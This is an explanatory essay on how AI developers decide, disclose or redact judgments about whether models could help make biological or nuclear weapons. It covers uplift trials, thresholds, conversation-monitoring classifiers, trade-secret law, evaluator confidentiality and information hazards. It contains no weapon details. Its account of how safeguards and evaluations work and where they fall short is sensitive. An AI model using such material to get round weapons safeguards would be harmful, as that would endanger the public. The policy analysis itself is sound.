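# Secrecy and disclosure of AI developers' judgments about nuclear and biological weapons risk

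## What a dangerous-capability judgment is and who makes it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause mass harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and several of the tests concern biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The capability judgment is the developer's conclusion, based on the results and any other evidence it has, about how much the model could help someone make a weapon. It usually appears in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model at its release. The developer may never publish some of the evidence behind the judgment, because it treats that evidence as a trade secret, thinks it too dangerous to publish, or never received it from the government agency that holds it.

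In May 2025 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Safeguards are measures that stop misuse, such as refusals, filters on conversations and protection against theft. Anthropic's policy tied the stronger set to a threshold, which is a capability level written down in advance. This threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but wrote in the system card that it "could not conclusively rule out" the capability. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the public announcement, left open the option of removing the new protections if later testing cleared the model.

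### Five things a developer can disclose or withhold

That decision had five parts, and Anthropic could have published or withheld each of them separately.

One is the raw test result. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points.

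The next step is interpretation, a view of what such numbers mean outside the test. Anthropic regarded written plans as a much weaker proxy for a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that people seldom write down). It also noted that all the participants hit critical failures. The judgment is whether this evidence meets the threshold. Here Anthropic could not rule out significant help for people with basic training, but could rule out the next level up, substantial help for state weapons programmes. It then decided to release the model with safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons.

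Anthropic disclosed these parts unevenly. It published the average scores from the planning trial but left some other results and pass marks out of the card, though it gave outside testers its complete assessment. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's longer account of the safeguards, omits the attack scenarios the company prioritised, to avoid making attempts more likely. Readers of both documents can see the judgment, an outline of the safeguards and many scores, but can only partly follow the reasoning that connects them.

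A reader also cannot infer the judgment from the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic did this even though it had judged the underlying model to be below its threshold for novel weapons.

Suppose a developer publishes only the sentence "We tested the model and found no serious risk." This discloses the judgment but none of the evidence, including what the tests were, whether the tested version refused to answer questions, and how close the model came to the threshold. In the planning trial, for example, Anthropic's analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the control group's score. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, reached 1.70 times that score, and Opus 4 reached 2.53 times. "Below the limit" would have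 been true of both models, but Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, because risk depends on safeguards as well as capability. "No serious risk" can mean that the model is unable to help, or that it could help a great deal but filters are preventing it. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as able to give significant help with known weapons, but called the remaining risk low, though "still not negligible", because of the safeguards. A stolen copy of the model would not include the filters.

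### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. In the planning trial it was a ratio, the assisted group's average divided by the control group's, and 63 over 25 gives the 2.5 or so that Anthropic reported for Opus 4. At 2.8 or below the company considered the risk acceptable, and at 5 or above it saw significant additional risk. The upper figure is an odd one. When people with only the internet already score 25%, a perfect 100% amounts to an uplift of 4, so no model could have reached 5 on the ratio. (Anthropic also allowed an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

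The choice of comparison matters just as much. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is the right baseline because it is the most accessible alternative. But on Deloitte's rubric, people using the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as the control group. If the two trials are comparable, people using Opus 4 would have scored only about 1.65 times as high as those using Sonnet 3.7. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's report of low uplift "over existing tools" unless it names the tools.

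Uplift on written tasks may also fail to carry over to a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with the internet alone. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift. All eight did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had assumed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle either point.

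A model can also score low because the testers did not put enough effort into getting its best performance, which is called elicitation. For Opus 4, Anthropic used versions without refusals where it had them, gave the model search and biology tools, and rewrote its prompts after studying failures.

### Ruling a capability out, and failing to

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. Most are rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, because a model that cannot do certain component tasks presumably cannot do the whole task. Rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, have a higher bar and cost far more to run, since they typically need trials with human participants.

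A high score on a rule-out test means that the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, not that the model has one. For instance, Anthropic used the expert average of 22.1% as its threshold on a set of virology questions with images. Even Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without the stronger safeguards, had already exceeded it. The company concluded that the test was saturated, meaning that it no longer usefully distinguished between models.

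A developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability, show that it lacks it, or show neither. Anthropic had shown neither for Opus 4, and under its policy it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Another developer could treat the same result as a pass and truthfully write that it had found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold. Readers of system cards should check whether the developer ruled the capability out or only failed to find it, because the two claims sound similar.

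### Why exact scores still need a human decision

Opus 4 passed the planning trial with a score of 2.53, below the limit of 2.8. Anthropic decided that this was too close to the limit to clear the model, and it also considered other evidence. Biosecurity staff from Deloitte spent three days probing the model and noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. They also saw critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

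There is no formula for combining a ratio, a virology score and a specialist's impression into one judgment. On two long virology tasks, a score below 0.50 would have ruled out a dangerous capability, a score above 0.80 would have ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle range, but Anthropic still cleared it, partly because Deloitte found that it performed much like its predecessor.

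Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgment because the threshold concerns what people with a basic technical background could actually do towards a weapon of mass harm, and nobody can run that experiment. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in reality, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how exactly the company had got from its tests to its conclusion about Opus 4, which is a fair question for any developer. Specialists also disagree about the same model. Of three chemistry experts who probed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third scored it 0.

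Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Specialist teams, including one for biology, test the model and write a report, which a separate internal team called Alignment Stress Testing criticises. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, and the chief executive then make the final decision. Outside experts give advice, but everyone who decides works for the company that wants to sell the model. In the same card, Anthropic warned that confidently ruling out its higher thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because models were approaching the maximum scores on the tests used to do so.

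Anthropic used its discretion to treat Opus 4 more cautiously than the trial result required. A company could use the same discretion to explain away an unwelcome result, and outsiders can only tell which it has done if it publishes its reasons along with its results.

### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and is close to the threshold the company applied to Opus 4. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it when it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic updated the CB-2 threshold during the year, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so judgments from different months are not strictly comparable.

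In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and placed it below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic reached the same judgment on both thresholds for Mythos 5.1. It cited the model's weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch, but still applied the expanded biology safeguards.

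Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. OpenAI also uses two levels, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate biological tests for "High" and "Critical" capability.

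The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they come out, agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but criticized the method. Graders had estimated that reproducing the work of teams using the model would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes a partial remedy. Since Anthropic already adds protections before a model crosses CB-2, developers could define warning levels below it, each tied to how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Readers could then at least compare the next verdict with those levels.

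### How biological and nuclear testing differ

Almost all of the detail above comes from biology, because a company can do its own testing in that field. Scientists publish much of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic could hire Deloitte and the specialist organisations SecureBio and Signature Science to write questions, and it could compare the model's answers with those of people with doctorates in the field. The material obstacles have also shrunk. Anthropic pointed to cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised reagent kits and easy access to common laboratory equipment, which make know-how a larger share of the obstacles an attacker still faces.

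Nuclear weapons differ on both counts. Governments keep the decisive design knowledge classified, so a private tester can check a model's textbook physics but has no reference answers for the questions that matter most. A weapon also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can make and states guard closely, so good advice alone helps a would-be builder less.

Anthropic did not test Opus 4 for nuclear risks itself. It relied on a partnership that began in February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. The NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The developer therefore has only a summary of the nuclear evidence, whereas in biology it knows more than it publishes.

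### Who might learn a judgment, and what they could do with it

Staff can challenge the reasoning while the release can still be changed. A board of directors can delay the launch or replace executives who insist on it. Rival developers can look for the same capability in their own models and copy the safeguards that work. They already share some tests, including the virology questions with images, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Outside reviewers can repeat the tests or find flaws in them if the developer shares its evidence as well as its conclusion.

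Governments can combine the judgment with what they know about hostile groups, prepare their health and security agencies, and restrict the model where the law allows it. Members of the public can decide whether to trust the developer, press for rules, and check any reasoning the developer publishes. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* does such a check using only published evidence. But the public also includes the few people who want a nuclear or biological weapon, and they could learn from a detailed enough finding which model to use and which steps it can help with.

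## Trade secrets: how commercial confidentiality can hide a risk judgment

Unless a law requires disclosure, a company needs no legal reason to stay silent about a model. Trade secret law becomes relevant when the company wants to stop someone else, such as a former employee or a contractor, from talking, or when a law requires a public report but lets the company leave trade secrets out. In both cases, the information must qualify as a trade secret. That is usually easy to show for source code, and harder for a judgment that a model could help someone make a weapon.

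### The legal test

The US definition of a trade secret dates from 1996, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended it in 2016. GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives the text, which covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including methods and procedures. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, which include reverse engineering and independent discovery. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, divides the definition into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable protection, and value that comes from the secrecy.

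The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has almost the same three elements, but its preamble describes commercial value more broadly. Information can have such value if disclosing it would harm the holder's "business or financial interests", as long as the holder has a legitimate interest in confidentiality. The directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. A company in Europe therefore cannot escape a duty to disclose information just by calling it a trade secret, and needs an exception in the law that created the duty.

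### Five things an AI company might want to keep secret

A company that restricts access and has staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements can satisfy the reasonable-protection element for its training methods, its test questions, a test score, the sentence "this model could help a novice make a known pathogen", and a description of a weak safeguard. Lawyers would argue about whether each item meets the other two elements.

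Training methods are easy to justify as trade secrets because a rival that learned them could build a better model or save money, and outsiders usually cannot work them out from the finished product. Secrecy is harder to justify for general statements about training. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a new rule of thumb for filtering training data. The rule might well be a trade secret, but the company could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

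Unpublished test questions probably qualify as trade secrets too, because specialists are expensive and a rival could use the questions without paying anyone to write them. The claim is weaker against rivals that already have the questions through an industry body, and the rightful owner may be the contractor that wrote them. Companies also have a good reason to hide test questions because a later model may see the answers in training, which would make the test worthless. That harm concerns the quality of the test and would exist even if no rival could profit from the questions.

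A test score is less clearly a trade secret, because it shows a rival how well a model did but not how to match it. A company's lawyer could still argue that an unreleased model's score reveals the company's progress. In the Lawfare article *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) accepts that even the fact that a developer has achieved a capability could be a trade secret. Once the model is on sale, the claim is weaker because rivals can test it themselves. It keeps some force because outsiders normally get a version that refuses dangerous questions, and few of them can afford a trial with human participants. Anthropic published its planning-trial averages for Opus 4, which would also make it awkward for another company to claim that such numbers are too valuable to publish.

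The sentence about the pathogen has the weakest claim of the five to trade secret protection under US law, at least after release. It contains no method, and its secrecy protects the company mainly from worried customers, journalists and regulators, whereas the statute concerns secrecy from people who could obtain economic value from the information. (Before 2016 it referred to "the public" instead.) A lawyer for the company could answer that a rival might quote the sentence to win customers. That argument would be easier to make in Europe, where information can have commercial value because its disclosure would harm business interests. Opposing counsel would say that no company has a legitimate interest in hiding a danger to the public.

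It is harder to say whether a safeguard's weakness is a trade secret. A rival's engineers might save months by learning that a certain kind of filter fails, and Hattingh lists knowledge of what does not work among possible trade secrets. But the person most interested in the flaw is an attacker trying to get past the filter, so the honest reason for withholding the details is security. A company that discloses only the share of dangerous requests its filters missed tells a rival very little.

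A recent case shows how a judge might treat such claims. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025, saying that the law would destroy its secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The lawyers Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) report in *Trade Secrets 2026* that he accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract. PPC Land (2026) notes that a company in these courts has to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unusual. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November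 but had published no decision by 28 November.

A company defending the pathogen sentence under that standard would have to explain how a rival could use it, but only if someone took the company to court or it went to court itself. As *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, most companies simply assert trade secrecy even where the information may not qualify, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does without some form of disclosure.

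### How a judgment disappears

A company can hide a risk judgment most simply by redacting its own report. Its lawyers decide what counts as a trade secret, and they work for the party that wants the secret kept. They have some reason for restraint. The law firm ZwillGen has warned developers covered by California's AI safety law, SB 53, that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures and that misleading statements may bring civil liability. Readers can also see from a black bar that something is missing. If the company writes a separate public version and leaves the passage out, readers may have no sign of the omission.

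Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements first. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The evaluation covered automated AI research and loss of control, not weapons, but the terms METR worked under could apply to any subject. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

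METR says OpenAI did not use that veto. The two had an informal understanding that the review was only about confidentiality, and METR changed none of its conclusions or its tone. METR's Sato listed the cuts made to an earlier report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these cuts looks like censorship of a finding. METR still told readers not to rely on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, which seems right. Readers know about the veto because METR chose to disclose it. An evaluator more worried about its next contract might not have mentioned it, and a consultancy paid to grade tests may have no right to publish anything.

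Employees know the most about a developer's risk judgments and also have the most to lose by disclosing them. Under the US statute, someone who reveals a trade secret despite a duty to keep it can owe damages, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages if the breach was wilful and malicious. The Ninth Circuit's instruction also covers facts that an employee has only memorised. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describes AI companies suing competitors and former staff over trade secrets.

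A company can also enforce confidentiality by firing people. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot judge who is right, partly because the disputed material is confidential. Either way, the firings give colleagues who doubt a weapons judgment a reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator.

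A company can also hide a risk judgment without claiming a trade secret. It can report the average score and omit the best one. It can write that "experts informed our assessment" without adding what they thought, or that it "did not find evidence" of a capability it hardly looked for. It can also publish late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Limits on redaction do not prevent these practices, because the company redacts nothing.

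### The case for disclosure, and the replies

The case for letting outsiders see these judgments rests on four premises:

1. The public bears much of the risk if a model helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about whether the model could do so.
3. The developer gains from releasing the model.
4. Nobody outside can tell a justified redaction from a convenient one.

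If all four hold, the developer should not make the final decision about what to withhold. Even honest people who want a product to launch will tend to find reasons why a troubling paragraph is commercially sensitive.

It is hard to deny that the public bears the risk, but that doesn't mean the public should receive the evidence. Anything published would also reach rival companies and foreign intelligence services. A description of how a developer gets the best performance out of a model, for instance, could help a foreign laboratory improve its own. Hattingh concedes in his commentary on xAI that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's interest in training data. The danger of helping rivals is a good reason to share methods with a smaller audience, but not to hide the conclusion about risk, which would teach a foreign laboratory little about building models.

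Developers also do not hold all the evidence. The NNSA has the nuclear results, and anyone can test a released model. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) say that judging when a capability becomes a concrete security risk requires experts on weapons and conflict, but that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. METR could test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails only because OpenAI supplied one. Before release, outsiders depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to share.

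Developers have an incentive to be cautious because they have a lot to lose if someone uses their model in an attack, and some have accepted commercial costs to reduce risk. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. Herzog and colleagues mention this case but add that the industry "has often stopped short" of restricting models it can sell. Losses from an attack are also uncertain and may come years later, and the company may share the blame with others, while a launch brings in revenue immediately.

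A better objection is that disclosure puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that looks hard for dangerous capabilities and reports them gets alarming headlines, while a rival that barely tests can truthfully say it has found nothing. Customers may then move to the less careful company. This is a serious problem with voluntary disclosure but a weaker objection to a common rule, because a candid developer stands out less when every developer has to report the same things. The rule would also have to require a minimum amount of testing, or the company that barely tests would keep its advantage.

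Some outsiders can often check a developer's redactions. Evaluators see confidential material, courts can order developers to produce it, and some laws let officials ask for the full text. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that readers cannot check the redactions, and that the outsiders who could either need the developer's permission to speak or need a reason to start looking.

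The most worrying objection to disclosure is that if any written doubt could become public, managers may order fewer tests and staff may voice their doubts in meetings but not in writing. The public would then have full access to a record that contained less, and the company would make worse decisions. Lawyers in other fields give clients similar advice, so the fear is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown. Requiring companies to run certain tests and record dissent would limit it, as would sending raw working notes to a confidential reviewer and publishing only the conclusion, the main evidence and the extent of disagreement.

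*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists trade secrets, security and innovation among the interests that people often weigh against transparency. The report nonetheless holds that the industry is not at the "Pareto frontier", the point beyond which more transparency would mean giving up something else of value. This is probably true for weapons judgments, because a company could publish the pathogen sentence and the split among its experts without revealing anything about how it trains models.

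### Could trade-secret exemptions make transparency laws backfire?

Hattingh's Lawfare article discusses bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would make developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. All four bills let developers redact trade secrets. Hattingh accepts that trade secrets deserve protection but objects that the bills always put them ahead of the public's interest in knowing about those risks.

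He sees two immediate dangers. The first is that some redactions will be legal and still make the document useless. For example, a company may remove the whole description of a new and efficient testing procedure because a rival could copy it from a single sentence about its basic idea. The second is that companies will redact information that is only arguably a trade secret when they have other, less valid reasons for hiding it. The bills had no procedure for contesting a redaction.

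Hattingh fears that broad trade-secret exemptions now will give AI companies a constitutionally protected expectation of secrecy, making it hard for later legislatures to demand more disclosure. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the government may have to pay compensation when it takes property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that publishing the data was a taking where Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. Monsanto had that expectation for data it submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not for data it submitted after a new law ended the promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court found that Philip Morris had such an expectation about its ingredients even without a promise, because the law had traditionally let tobacco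 companies keep them secret.

The two immediate dangers show that a law may achieve little, but not that it would make things worse. Without the law, the company could withhold the same passage and would not have to mark the gap. The public is worse off only if it trusts a document more because the law required it. That can happen, and it is roughly what critics mean by "transparency washing". But a published plan with missing passages still gives critics something specific to question.

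The constitutional danger is that today's law would backfire by weakening later laws. That danger is probably smaller than Hattingh suggests, at least for risk judgments. Under *Monsanto*, a new law can reach information that a company submits after the rules have changed. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about half a year, so a judgment about any one of them soon becomes outdated. If a legislature ended the exemption next year, the company might keep its secrets about this year's models but would have to disclose its judgments about the next ones. The danger is greater for testing methods, which a company may develop over years and reuse.

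Hattingh's later commentary also provides a reason to keep some exemption. He thinks that laws such as SB 53 are safer from constitutional challenge than AB 2013, partly because they exempt trade secrets, so a disclosure law may need an exemption to survive. An exemption would not protect the law from every challenge, however. xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* considers that free-speech claim a greater threat to other disclosure laws than the trade-secret claim.

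The xAI case is the best support for Hattingh's complaint about unchallenged redactions. AB 2013 has no trade secret exemption, so xAI had to sue, and it lost the first round because it could not or would not say exactly what its secret was. Under a law with an exemption, a company in the same position can redact the information and has to convince a judge only if an official challenges the redaction.

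Hattingh proposes two changes. The first would bar a company from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to be "reasonably" informed about the nature and extent of a catastrophic risk. The second would require companies to send their redactions and reasons to the state's attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company and considering other ways to convey the same point. Hattingh ranks this review second, but it matters more here, because a company that already interprets "trade secret" broadly will set a low bar for "reasonably informed" if nobody checks.

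### Two experts out of five

Suppose a company asks five biosecurity experts whether its new model has crossed the threshold for helping novices make known pathogens. Two say yes and three say no, and the company sides with the three and releases the model without stronger safeguards. Its internal report has a paragraph about the split. In the public version, the company blacks out that paragraph as a trade secret and writes, accurately, that it "consulted external experts and concluded that the model remains below the threshold".

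A reader who knew about the split would want to hear the reasons for it and would treat the conclusion as a close call. The company may still have been right, since the three could have known more about the relevant laboratory work, or the two could have been cautious on principle.

The claim that a split among experts is a trade secret looks weak. If the paragraph reporting the split also describes the experts' questions or the company's test design, the company could redact those phrases and leave the count. A rival could do little with the fact that two out of five experts said yes. Anthropic has published such a split, among the three chemistry experts who probed Mythos 5.1. A company that calls its own split commercially valuable would have to explain how it differs from Anthropic's.

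Several people could learn about the paragraph:

- **The five experts.** Each knows their own answer. If they worked separately, the two who said yes may not know about each other, and comparing notes could breach their confidentiality agreements. A dissenter who reads the public report will notice only that it does not mention any dissent.
- **Staff who saw the internal report.** They know the whole story and can raise it inside the company. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk. A channel of that kind may lead back to the managers who approved the redaction, and taking the paragraph to a journalist could cost an employee their job. The European directive protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in the public interest, but an honest disagreement among experts may be none of these.
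- **An outside evaluator.** If the company shares its full assessment, the evaluator will see the split at once. On terms like METR's, it would need the company's approval to publish a conclusion that relies on it. It could still decline to endorse the judgment, which attentive readers might notice.
- **A government official.** With a right to see the full text, an official could find the paragraph in minutes. They would first have to ask, and the black bar is the best prompt they will get. If the company had left the paragraph out of the public version without a mark, the official might never think of asking.
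- **A court.** After an attack or a lawsuit, a judge could order the company to produce the report. The judge could also keep it confidential during the case, and by then the model would have been on sale for months or years.

Rival developers and independent researchers could discover the capability by testing the released model, but not how the experts voted. An ordinary reader can only see the redaction and ask the company how many experts it consulted and whether they agreed. If the company refuses to answer such simple questions, the reader learns something from the refusal, but not how many experts there were or which way they leaned.

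If an attorney general did challenge the redaction, the company could drop the trade secret claim and defend the redaction on security grounds instead, arguing that would-be attackers could learn from the paragraph which model is worth trying. For biological weapons, that argument is sometimes correct.

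## Biological risk: when publishing a finding could itself do harm

A company that redacts a finding for security reasons is claiming that the finding is an information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because people who know a bomb is possible have more reason to try to build one.

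Bostrom calls it an attention hazard when merely pointing to information increases risk, even if the information is already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and an expert who singles out the promising ones shortens the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples in which attention prompted a weapons programme without anyone publishing a method. Japan began its programme after taking the Western powers' renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that the weapons were useful. Al-Qaeda began one in response to American concern about bioterrorism.

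A sentence can be both a trade secret and an information hazard, but the two grounds for secrecy protect different people. Trade secrecy protects the owner from rivals. An information hazard threatens people outside the company, so it is a reason for silence whoever profits, and it would apply equally to a university or to a company about to close. Unlike a trade secret, it can also survive publication, since drawing attention to known information may still be dangerous. (Bostrom's typology is broad enough to include a firm's loss of intellectual property, as a hazard to the firm. In biosecurity the term usually means a danger to the public.)

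The hazard usually lies in particular details rather than in a whole finding. Lewis and colleagues consider information most dangerous when it adds significantly to what is already widely available, and when it supplies the piece an attacker would find hardest to discover, which may be tacit knowledge. A developer can remove such a detail from a report and publish the rest. Bostrom himself warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A company that cites a hazard to justify secrecy should therefore be able to tell at least a confidential reviewer which detail would help an attacker, and how.

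### The industry's three tiers

The most specific guidance on what to withhold comes from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of an evaluation by who should see them. The Forum based the tiers on discussions among experts and its member firms, whose reports the tiers would shape.

| Tier | What it contains | Who may see it | Reason given |
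|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question, field, outline of methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, harmless sample tasks, main findings, limitations | Anyone | Builds trust and helps researchers compare studies, with minimal hazard |
| 2. Trusted networks | Full threat models (accounts of how an attack might proceed), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Useful for safety research, but could help or attract attackers if public |
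| 3. Private | Specific weaknesses of a model, details of training data, private datasets | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Risks outweigh benefits even within a trusted network |

Tier 1 allows a fair amount of disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing a model's accuracy on tests and its overall risk level, both before and after safeguards. It also recommends publishing one sample question from each set, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. A developer may share a weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

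But Tier 2 includes the detailed interpretation of results, which readers of the Opus 4 system card could only partly follow. The Forum would let developers publish some of this at a high level, but developers could often publish more. For example, explaining why Opus 4's planning-trial score was too close to the limit would involve no dangerous biology. Tier 2 also includes elicitation techniques, although the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these to be public. It suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation.

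The Forum also mixes commercial and security reasons for withholding information. It would keep some test methods from the public because they contain hazardous knowledge, and others because they are proprietary. It cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as grounds for withholding details of training data. Developers who follow the tiers should therefore state the reason for each omission.

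The recommended amount of detail also depends on the result. If a model crosses a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more transparency when a developer claims a model lacks a capability, which makes sense because failed attempts give an attacker less to copy. Yet the public would then learn least about the most dangerous models. A sudden drop in detail could also alert attackers, so developers would do better to decide what they will publish before testing. The tiers mainly address what is safe to share, while a separate reporting standard, STREAM, covers the information readers need.

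### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

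The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the two draft papers. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. The board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without details that could help someone misuse the research. The general result was already public because Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta that September.

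In March 2012 the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers and additional data. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers posed no immediate danger. Knowing the mutations might also help health agencies monitor flu in animals and people. And the United States could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on by withholding such information.

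The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. They thought Fouchier's revised paper would be immediately useful to people who wanted to do harm, and they doubted that flu surveillance would benefit soon. Eighteen experts who read the same drafts could not agree on how dangerous the details were. That is a reason to be wary when a company claims, without explanation, that a detail is hazardous or safe.

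The board also had a practical reason to abandon redaction. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns as saying "there wasn't a good international mechanism for forwarding the details" to people who needed them. According to CTV News, export control laws would have prevented the researchers from sharing the redacted data, and one member said the board would have preferred to keep the redactions. The reversal therefore supports full openness less than it first appears to. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

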